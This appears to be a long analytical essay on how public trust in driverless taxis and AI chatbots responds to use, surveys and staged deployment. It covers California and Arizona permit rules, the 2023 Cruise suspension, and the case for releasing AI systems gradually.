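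Taxi and ride-hailing drivers probably meet driverless taxis more often than anyone else, since they work on the same streets all day. No researcher seems to have surveyed them both before and after the cars arrived. In Wuhan, ride-hailing drivers were much less likely than other people to answer Cai and Wang's survey. If the angriest people are the least likely to reply, surveys will underestimate opposition.

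Drivers' views are easier to see in politics. In 2023 the Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, backed a California bill to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York still requires a human operator in self-driving taxis.

A rule like this protects jobs as well as passengers, so drivers' demands for oversight are hard to interpret. A pollster could ask drivers whether they would still want a human on board if the cars were much safer without one. Those who said yes would mainly be defending their jobs, which is reasonable, but improving the cars' driving would not change their minds.

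Many people who don't drive for a living share the worry. In late 2021, 85% of American adults expected ride-hailing and delivery workers to lose their jobs to driverless vehicles, according to a University of California San Diego analysis of 4,631 adults reported by HealthDay (2026). About 46% thought the vehicles would widen the gap between rich and poor, and about 6% thought they would narrow it.

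The survey is five years old, and few respondents could have ridden in a driverless car when it was conducted. People who knew more about the technology were more willing to ride, though they often remained worried about jobs and inequality.

### Control, consultation or a secure job

Whether workers welcome or resent a system might depend on whether they control it, whether anybody consulted them, and whether they expect to keep their jobs.

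Much of the evidence is consistent with the idea that people accept AI more when they control how they use it. People in the British experiment decided what to do with ChatGPT's answers, and they came away more positive. The less fearful users in Hartley and colleagues' study mostly kept AI to supporting tasks. But none of these studies deliberately varied control, and people with secure jobs may have more freedom to choose how they use AI, so job security could explain some of the pattern.

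The evidence for consulting workers about AI is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Workers with no say in how their employer uses AI report lower job satisfaction, according to Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025). But employers who consult their staff probably treat them better in other ways too, which could explain the difference. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) used a survey experiment to test the idea more directly. Offering workers a voice in automation didn't make them expect it to be better for their job security, and the estimated effect was, if anything, slightly negative.

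In the same experiment, offering a bonus helped a little, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. A bonus doesn't protect anyone from dismissal, but workers may have taken it as a sign that their employer planned to keep them and share the gains.

The Gallup surveys also suggest that how afraid workers are depends a lot on what they believe about their employer. Frequent AI users were more afraid than other workers, but the gap was smaller if they strongly agreed that their organization cared about their wellbeing, by up to 9 points in the working paper and 11.1 in the Gallup article. Good management made little difference to fear among people who rarely used AI.

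Makridis concludes that managers can calm workers by explaining what AI is for and how it will change their roles. Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A simpler reading is that a company planning to cut jobs gives its staff good reason to feel both uncared for and afraid, and kinder managers wouldn't prevent the cuts.

The best explanation is therefore probably job security, together with some share of the gains. It would account for why the bonus helped and giving workers a say didn't, and why people who had gained from using AI worried less than people who had only handed tasks to it. It also fits the robot studies, in which worse job prospects seem to matter more than working beside a robot. Support for this is moderate at best, because the bonus experiment measured expectations rather than experience and most of the other evidence is correlational.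 It is also somewhat circular to say that people who feel secure in their jobs are less afraid of losing them.

A company introducing an AI system one team at a time could test whether job security makes workers more accepting of it. The company could promise a random half of the teams that nobody would lose their job to the system for two years, and ask everyone the same questions before the system arrived and every few months afterwards. The questions would have to cover opinions of the AI as well as fear of dismissal, since the promise would reduce that fear even if it didn't change workers' opinions. If the protected teams also came to trust the system more than the other teams did, and to want fewer limits on it, that would suggest job security increases acceptance. If they didn't, employers would have to look more closely at how the system behaves and who controls it.

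## Whether using one AI system changes views of AI in general

Workers who found an AI tool useful often still worried about what AI would do to jobs, so accepting one system doesn't have to mean accepting AI in general. But a good experience could improve people's views of other AI systems or the companies that make them, or lead people to want fewer limits on AI.

Researchers who study contact between social groups have a parallel idea, the secondary transfer effect, in which meeting one group improves people's opinion of groups they haven't met. In 2009 Thomas Pettigrew found in German survey data that people who had more contact with foreigners also thought better of some other groups, such as gay and homeless people. In 2010 Nicole Tausch and colleagues reported that Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland who had more contact with each other were more favorable to racial minorities.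 The usual explanation is that people first warm to the group they have met and then to groups that seem similar.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and may only show that tolerant people mix more and like more groups. Any transfer is also probably small. In Lowe's review, contact improved people's attitudes to a group less than their attitudes to the members they had met, and the effect on attitudes to a group they have never met is probably smaller still.

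If using an AI system changes views of AI in general more when the system resembles what people think of as AI, a ride in a driverless taxi should have little effect on those views. When Pew asked people in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Chatbots are therefore a better place to look for this effect.

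People draw distinctions between uses of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI that helps a human expert and to distrust AI that replaces human judgment. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the share of people in nine countries who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 24% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Only 12% were comfortable with news produced entirely by AI.

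### Where users and non-users differ

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows which opinions go with use. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed about 1,300 American adults in early 2026 and again in the summer. It sorted them by how often they had used AI in the past month:

| Opinion | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research | 72% | 52% | 31% |
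| AI will be good for education | 44% | 23% | 14% |
| AI will be good for the country | 29% | 14% | 9% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| The government has regulated AI too little | 63% | 70% | 71% |

Heavy users are much more hopeful about medicine and education but about as worried as everyone else about jobs and privacy. Most also want more regulation, just as riders in driverless cars still wanted communities to have a say. Non-users are more often undecided, but among people with an opinion, there is only a modest gap in worry about jobs (60% of heavy users against 67% of non-users).

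People who expect good things from AI have more reason to use it, which could explain much of the hopefulness among heavy users. But if heavy users were enthusiastic about every aspect of AI, or if good experiences improved their views of every aspect, they should also worry less about jobs and privacy. Using AI may have given them new worries that offset their enthusiasm, and a one-off comparison can't rule this out.

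Frequent users seem to trust AI companies more. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports whose judgment on AI regulation people would trust more, an AI company's chief executive's or their member of Congress's. Adults overall chose Congress by 34% to 26%, while daily users chose the executive by 44% to 34%. The executive's larger share among daily users was matched by a smaller share who were unsure.

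### Use and trust since 2024

Repeated surveys can show whether trust rose as more people took up chatbots. Pew found that the share of adults using them rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Between those surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The new wording probably leaves out some people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the true rise may be larger. Pew also asked how confident people were that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

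The polling company Morning Consult asks whether people trust particular brands to "do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averages net trust, the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, across ten AI brands. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* measures confidence in AI to act in the public interest, though its online samples were not random.

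| Pollster | Use | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 to February 2026 | Use chatbots: 33% to 49% | Little or no confidence in AI companies: 59% to 59% |
| Laughlin, to April 2026 | Use chatbots: 31% (May 2024) to 49% | Net trust in AI brands: 6.2 (January 2025) to 12.1 (October 2025) to 8.5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025 to March 2026 | Never use AI tools: 33% to 27% | More harm than good in daily life: 44% to 55% |
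| Rutgers, late 2024 to summer 2026 | Have used a major AI tool: 50% to 72% | Confident that AI acts in the public interest: 46% to 46% |

Use rose in all four, while opinion stayed flat or worsened over at least the last part of the period. If using a chatbot had given a quarter of Pew's new users confidence in the companies, the 59% should have dropped by about 4 points (0.16 × 25).

Morning Consult's trust score, however, nearly doubled during 2025 before it began to fall, and in April 2026 it was still above its starting point. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar reversal, with the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good falling from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rising to 39% in 2026. AI use rose throughout, so it can't by itself explain why opinion improved and then worsened.

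Opinion may have turned again since. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that favorable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, while unfavorable views fell from 51% to 45%. Some of that change may be chance, but very little of it can come from people trying AI for the first time that month.

### When sceptics become users

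The share of users who trust AI can fall even if nobody loses trust. Suppose that 300 of a town's 1,000 adults use a chatbot, and 180 of them trust AI. Of the 700 non-users, 140 trust it. Over the next year, 200 non-users start using the chatbot. Sixty of them already trusted AI, and another 10 come to trust it through using the chatbot. Nobody else changes their mind. The share of users who trust AI falls from 60% to 50%, even though 10 more adults trust it than before.

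| | Trust AI before | Trust AI a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 180 of 300 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Non-users | 140 of 700 (20%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |
| All adults | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

Trust in AI has fallen by 10 points among users and by 4 among non-users, although the only people who changed their minds became more trusting. Both figures fell because some non-users became users. These new users trusted AI less than the existing users did, but more than the people who still don't use it.

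Something like this may be happening in the United States. In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots, but that gap has since closed. Women are warier of AI than men are, and 33% of women expect it to affect them badly over the next 20 years, while 17% expect it to affect them well. A company that surveyed only its own customers could easily mistake the arrival of these warier users for disappointment with its product.

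But the changing mix of users can't explain the declines in the national surveys, because those cover all adults, and their average can fall only if some people change their answers. In the town, trust among all adults went up.

They may not have trusted AI before, though. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 7. Much of the increase could therefore come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

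### Errors people see for themselves

Trust could also fall because people who use AI more see more of its mistakes first-hand. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

These encounters are negative contact, but they don't seem to have driven the national decline. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of adults who trust AI's information most or almost all of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026, even though expectations of harm jumped. Gallup found that people had become less likely since 2023 to say that AI is worse than humans at driving and at giving financial and medical advice. In a Pew survey, 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots help keep them informed, while 10% said the opposite. People seem to think AI is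 getting better at its tasks but still expect it to do more harm.

### Jobs, politics and the companies

The remaining explanation, that people judge AI's effects on society separately from the product on their phones, fits the evidence best. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Laughlin notes that trust in AI brands began to fall amid news of deepfakes, mental-health incidents involving chatbots, and layoffs that companies attributed to AI.

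Changes in opinion that differ by party are even harder to attribute to use. In the Rutgers surveys, Democrats' confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. The two parties' supporters use chatbots at almost the same rate, 50% and 49% in Pew's survey, so more chatbot use can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. The change of president between the surveys is a likelier reason.

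The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,241 people twice. Over four months, their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed, but opposition to new data centers in their area rose by 12.5 points. The increase was similar among heavy users of AI (from 48% to 60%) and non-users (from 53% to 64%).

People also distinguish a product from its maker. In the United States, ChatGPT had a net trust score of 18, while its maker, OpenAI, scored about 9. Part of this gap may be due to OpenAI being less well known, since 44% of Americans had no opinion of it.

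People in different countries use largely the same software, but their trust in it has changed in different ways. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 8.2 in Brazil and 4.6 in Britain, but fell by 1.4 in the United States and 6.5 in Australia. In Japan the share of people using ChatGPT grew by 15.5 points and trust rose too. If chatbots' mistakes were the main cause of distrust, trust should have fallen in most of these countries. Local news and politics explain these differences better, although chatbots may also work better in some languages than in others.

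Use and worry are not completely separate, though, since heavier AI use at work went with more fear of losing a job.

### Trials that gave people a chatbot

The best evidence that use itself changes views of AI in general is still the British experiment, in which using ChatGPT made people more favorable to AI and less supportive of restricting it. But participants used ChatGPT for only one short session, in July 2023, before most of the changes in national opinion.

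Several longer trials exist, but they measured other things. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and Ramos, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. Of these, 89 were encouraged to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations, and the other 60 carried on as usual. In the encouraged group, attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points and the perception that AI has empathy rose by 26. A person could feel warmer toward a chatbot in these ways without trusting the company behind it.

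*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters, other matters or anything they liked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose AI, a human or both to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences shifted even when they had not chosen AI support. However, every group used ChatGPT, so there is no comparison with people who didn't use it.

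*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, but the main outcomes were loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has a better comparison because it randomly assigned some people to use the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks and others to an activity without AI. It examined people's social lives and how human the chatbot seemed to them.

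No trial lasting weeks seems to have measured opinions of AI in general, its makers or its regulation. Adding those questions would be easier than recruiting people who don't already use chatbots. About half of American adults don't use them, and only 5% of these non-users told Pew that they were very or extremely likely to start within a year, while 40% said they were not at all likely to. Very few non-users will therefore volunteer to talk to ChatGPT every day for a month.

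## What the evidence implies for staged deployment

Most people who haven't tried an AI system won't volunteer to, so how they first encounter it depends largely on how its maker releases it. Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, with a decision before each one. Driverless taxi companies have usually tested their cars with a human at the wheel, then carried invited passengers, then sold rides in a limited area, and finally let anyone ride.

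### The stages are getting shorter

Waymo took about three and a half years to go through these steps in Phoenix, where it invited its first passengers in 2017. In 2020, before driverless rides opened to the public, 5 to 10% of its rides had nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo (2020). Only early riders who had signed non-disclosure agreements could take those driverless rides. That stage taught Waymo's engineers a lot but gave everyone else in Phoenix very little to judge the cars by.

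Later cities have moved through the invitation stage much faster:

| City | First invited passengers | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2017 | October 2020 | About three and a half years |
| San Francisco | 2021 | June 2024 | Nearly three years |
| Dallas | February 2026 | August 2026 | Six months |
| San Diego and Tampa | September 2026 | October 2026 | Six weeks |

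*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on 2 September that Waymo was gradually admitting people in San Diego, Tampa and Denver after tens of thousands had signed up. Waymo said that by 14 October anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a car. Service areas now grow quickly too. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took about a week.

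Shorter stages make sense from an engineering standpoint, because a car in Tampa runs software that has already driven hundreds of millions of miles elsewhere. But if staging is also meant to give residents time to get used to the cars, experience in Phoenix is a poor substitute for local experience, since the people of Tampa were not exposed to the cars during those miles.

### Permits in California and Arizona

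Two California agencies control the steps. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* sets out four kinds of service:

| CPUC program | Human driver aboard | Company may charge | DMV permit needed |
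|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Testing with a driver |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | Testing without a driver |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment |

Since April 2026, the DMV has also required a company to drive 50,000 test miles with a human aboard and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars commercially, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles and how it runs them are safe. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) adds that companies need a modified permit for certain later changes.

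The distance alone is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers have about 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figures. A car five times as dangerous would expect

1.49 × 5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.75

injury crashes in 100,000 miles, and would finish the test without any about 47% of the time. Waymo's cars now cover 100,000 miles in California in less than seven hours. The safety case therefore has to do most of the work, and few residents will ever read one.

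Arizona requires much less. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company can run cars without a human driver once it has given the state a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police. The state adopted this approach in a 2018 governor's order and wrote much of it into law in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Waymo's slow progress in Phoenix was therefore largely its own choice.

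Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told investors that the company needed 33 months to get every approval it wanted in San Francisco, but three weeks for its next two cities, Phoenix and Austin (Wessling, 2022, *Cruise expanding robotaxi service to 2 more cities*).

### Waymo's pace and Cruise's

By August 2023, Cruise was running about 300 cars in San Francisco and Waymo about 100 (Michigan Public, *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year*, 2023). In July, Vogt had told investors to expect several times that scale within six months. Cruise also operated in Phoenix and Austin and had announced plans for Miami, Atlanta, Nashville, Dallas and Houston (Fortune, 2023).

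A week after the state let both companies expand, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet. Cruise continued to grow elsewhere, launching driverless rides in Houston even after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian on 2 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended its driverless permits, and Cruise grounded nearly 1,000 cars nationwide. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe performance and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a human driver, so the state in effect sent it back to the first stage.

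Waymo's permit allowed it to open its San Francisco service to everyone in August 2023, but it admitted people gradually from a waiting list until June 2024. By then nearly 300,000 people had signed up, according to Waymo (2024).

Two companies are too few to show whether Waymo fared better than Cruise because it expanded more slowly. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Michigan Public that people in the field had expected Cruise to have the worst accident, and faster growth did give Cruise more miles in which something could go wrong. But Cruise's cars may also have been less capable than Waymo's, a human driver caused the first impact in October, and growing more slowly would not have made the company honest about the dragging.

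Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warned at the time that discrediting one company discredits the whole industry. Any such damage in San Francisco doesn't seem to have lasted, since support for the cars there was much higher by 2025.

### The August 2023 decision

San Francisco had asked the CPUC for something close to standard staged deployment. It wanted Waymo's paid driverless cars kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and the fleet allowed to grow only by set amounts. It also wanted new measures of readiness, with the results public for at least 30 days before each expansion. Santa Monica asked for public review and corrections between phases.

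On 10 August the commission voted three to one to let both companies charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Before that, Waymo could charge for rides only with a human driver present, and Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night in part of the city (CPUC, 2023).

In *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the CPUC approved Waymo's application without limiting its area, hours or fleet size. It set no limits because its rules neither required growth to follow a particular sequence nor made permits depend on past performance, and because the DMV, which was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely, had already approved them for the whole city at all hours. The commission said it remained concerned about risks as fleets grew. Thirty-eight groups and officials wrote in favor of the application, including organizations of blind people and Mothers Against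 Drunk Driving.

The commission's treatment of the city's evidence is harder to defend. It dismissed the reports of blocked streets and fire engines as anecdotes, but it had never required the companies to report such incidents, as San Francisco (2023) objected in its application for a rehearing. Three days before the vote, Waymo disclosed for the first time that its staff had gone out to retrieve stopped cars 58 times, taking ten minutes on average. The fire chief testified that a fire can double in size in one minute.

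Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma cast the only vote against, after asking for a three-month delay so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. John Reynolds, who voted with the majority, had been Cruise's lawyer until 2021 and did not recuse himself, according to Mission Local (2023). He said in the CPUC's announcement that regulators did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. That lack of data was a reason to expand gradually, but the commission approved the full expansion at once.

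The state has since moved toward the city's position. The 2026 DMV rules give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency crews, let local emergency officials order cars out of an area within two minutes, and allow the DMV to limit a fleet's size, location or speed. But the CPUC still approves growth in large steps. According to Hubbard, its August 2026 approval let Waymo expand across 18 counties. The approval again left the pace to Waymo, which Hubbard quotes as promising a gradual rollout.

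### Why release a system gradually?

The simplest reason to stage deployment is that early failures are smaller. A fault that strands one self-driving car in ten leaves three cars blocking streets in a fleet of 30 and 400 in a fleet of 4,000. Staging also gives engineers and officials time to respond. The rules on emergency scenes exist because firefighters encountered the cars when there were a few hundred, although the state took almost three years to write down the lessons. If somebody collects the evidence from each stage, it can also inform the next.

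However, some faults appear only at scale. The San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, but a fleet of 30 would probably have coped. Years of careful, small-scale deployment would not have revealed that weakness, so the later stages need as much scrutiny as the first.

AI developers make a similar case for releasing their models gradually. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse between releases. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand new systems, adapt the economy and write regulation, and lets society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". He added that the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment could shift, in which case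 OpenAI would change its plans. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, was closer to a permit system, committing the company to have stronger safeguards in place before it deployed models above certain capability levels.

These companies earn money by releasing models, which gives them a reason to prefer releasing early. The argument doesn't depend on their motives, but the analogy with driverless taxis is loose. A taxi company limits where its cars go and who rides in them, whereas OpenAI's stages mostly limit how capable each model is. ChatGPT was open to nearly anyone from its first day in November 2022, so a fault in a chatbot can reach millions of people at once. Once a developer publishes a model for download, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it can't recall the copies as Cruise recalled its cars.

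Surveys since 2024 show that time to adjust has not made Americans warmer to AI either. This doesn't refute Altman's argument, because he promises people a chance to form a view, which may be unfavorable.

### Who bears the cost of an early release?

A gradual release exposes the public to unfinished systems, which can put people off. The slow shuttle in Norway did not win people over in a year of trials, and Cruise's cars increased opposition to driverless taxis in general. A company could avoid this by testing privately for longer, but a closed course would not show how its vehicles handle crowds at farmers' markets or fireworks displays.

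The early benefits also go mostly to the well-off, who are far more likely than poor people to have ridden in a driverless car. Waymo's October 2026 expansion included Manhattan Beach and La Jolla, two of the wealthiest seaside communities in California, though it also nearly doubled coverage on the east side of Orlando. In 2023 San Francisco complained that the state did not require Waymo to provide cars for wheelchair users. Cheaper rides may spread the benefits later, as has happened with many products, but pedestrians who can't afford the fare face the risks from the first test.

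A third worry is that the early stages of a deployment settle the matter before the public has decided. Each step seems too small to fight over, and by the last one the service has hundreds of thousands of users who would resent losing it. In San Diego, the local broadcaster KPBS reported the final approval in August 2026 under the headline "Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch" (Aere, 2026). In Toronto, the province rather than the city gave Waymo permission to test.

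Regulators can still reverse a decision if they have the power and use it. California took away Cruise's driverless permits overnight, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways. But both cases involved safety. A city whose residents simply preferred fewer cars on the road would have had no comparable way to stop either company, because the CPUC had refused to share its authority with cities.

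### Does one stage prepare people for the next?

The first stage of a deployment can be popular while the last is not, as in Toronto. Waymo began testing there in October 2026 and plans to carry passengers in 2028. In mid-November the polling firm Liaison Strategies called 1,000 residents, and Wilson reports that 64% supported tests with a human driver. Only 36% supported paid rides without one, while 51% opposed them, and strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters 30% to 13%.

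Asked what should happen next, residents split as follows:

| Preferred next step | Share |
|---|---|
| End testing | 18% |
| Keep testing with a driver, with no public driverless rides | 35% |
| Try driverless rides in selected areas | 30% |
| Ongoing paid service | 11% |

The first two answers total 53%, so a majority would not yet go beyond the stage Toronto has reached. With both rides at $20, 71% chose the car with a driver and 15% chose Waymo. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, its share rose only to 27%.

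This poll came only weeks after testing began, so it is better evidence of initial opinion in Toronto than of how testing affects it. If Liaison repeats the questions before the 2028 launch, the results will show whether two years of supervised cars changed anyone's mind about unsupervised ones. The Phoenix trial gives reason to doubt that they will, since participants who rode for months with a Waymo employee aboard became no more willing to ride without one.

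Bryan Reimer, the MIT automation researcher, gave more cautious advice in JD Power's June 2026 release, which reported a flat confidence index. He says that larger pilots and public education are not enough, and that companies also need to publish performance data and accept clear accountability. He suggests the best path may be "setting clear conditions and scaling only where evidence supports confidence". His research consortium has had support from more than 25 carmakers, insurers and suppliers, so this is not an opponent's view. His advice is untested, since nobody has compared cities that set such conditions with cities that did not.

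The conditions would need to be specific to be useful. A city could, for example, allow a fleet to double only if its cars had blocked emergency vehicles less than once per million miles over the previous six months. Residents would then know in advance what would slow the company's expansion, which San Franciscans did not know in 2023.

### When growth spreads bad news faster than rides

Suppose a company opens ten cities a year, each with a million adults, under these assumptions:

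- Every city gets 20 million driverless miles a year from the year it opens.
- One incident per 25 million miles makes national news.
- In each city 200,000 people will ever ride. Half of those who haven't yet ridden do so each year, which makes 100,000 in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third.

The first year's 200 million miles are about what Waymo now drives in a year, based on the 50 million a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The other numbers are invented.

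| Year | Cities | Miles (millions) | Incidents in the news | First-time riders (millions) | Fall in incident rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 8 | 1.00 | None |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 16 | 1.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 30 | 600 | 24 | 1.75 | 42% |
| 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 40 | 1.94 | 61% |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 80 | 2.00 | 80% |

By year ten the company drives ten times as many miles and has ten times as many incidents in the news, but only twice as many people take a first ride. The older cities still produce miles, and therefore incidents, long after they have run out of newcomers. The last column gives the fall in the incident rate, compared with year one, that would keep the number of incidents per new rider the same. For year ten it is

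1 − (2 ÷ 10) = 80%,

or one newsworthy incident per 125 million miles instead of one per 25 million. Holding the number of incidents at eight a year would take a 90% fall.

Indirect exposure therefore grows faster than direct exposure whenever miles grow by a larger factor than first-time riders. At a steady ten openings a year, this begins in year two. Opening cities faster has limited benefit. Even if openings doubled every year, incidents per million new riders would rise from 8 to about 12 before leveling off, and openings could not double for long because the United States has only about 55 metropolitan areas with more than a million people.

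The model leaves out two things that favor the company. Editors may lose interest in stalled cars, as they did in ordinary crashes. The number of people who have ridden would also grow, from 1 million after the first year to 18 million by year ten. If a good ride has a lasting effect and bad news fades, direct experience could eventually outweigh the news. But 18 million is only about 7% of American adults, too few to raise the national average by as much as 4 points.

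California's recent figures show that the incident rate can fall fast enough to offset growth in mileage. Hubbard reports that Waymo drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. A 15% drop in the collision rate would have kept the number of collisions level. The rate fell by about 42%, to 6.0 per million miles, and collisions went from 291 to 201. These figures cover only one quarter and include even the lightest contact, and complaints rose over the same period. Still, they suggest that regulators should make staged growth conditional on a falling incident rate, because a constant rate would mean more incidents each year as the fleet grows.

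### Should acceptance be the goal?

A company makes things worse if it gets people to accept an unreliable machine. People's trust in a machine should roughly match its reliability. In a 2004 review, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See called this calibrated trust. People who trust a system too little miss its benefits, and people who trust it too much rely on it where it fails.

The 2018 death in Tempe is an example of trusting too much. The backup driver was there to catch the software's mistakes, but federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This is a problem for the supervised stage, because the better the car drives, the harder it is for a human to keep watching. Pedestrians are also tempted to trust too much, and riders are already much more likely than other people to feel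 safe stepping out in front of a self-driving car.

Familiarity is also a bad guide to rare dangers. A passenger who has taken 200 smooth Waymo rides has covered about 850 miles. Waymo's cars have a crash serious enough to set off an airbag about 0.29 times per million miles. If that rate were a hundred times as high, about 98% of such passengers would still have had 200 rides without one. The passenger may be right to feel confident, but the rides are little evidence that the cars are safe.

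People also commonly trust a system too little. Few Los Angeles residents rate driverless vehicles safe from accidents, although Waymo has a better safety record on ordinary streets than human drivers. Better information should raise acceptance in that case. But after Waymo recalled cars that might drive into floodwater, better information should have made people less willing to ride in heavy rain until the company fixed the fault.

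Pollsters could ask residents, before and after each stage, how often they think self-driving cars crash compared with human drivers, and check their answers against the crash record. A stage would then count as a success if residents' estimates became more accurate, even if fewer of them wanted to ride in the cars.
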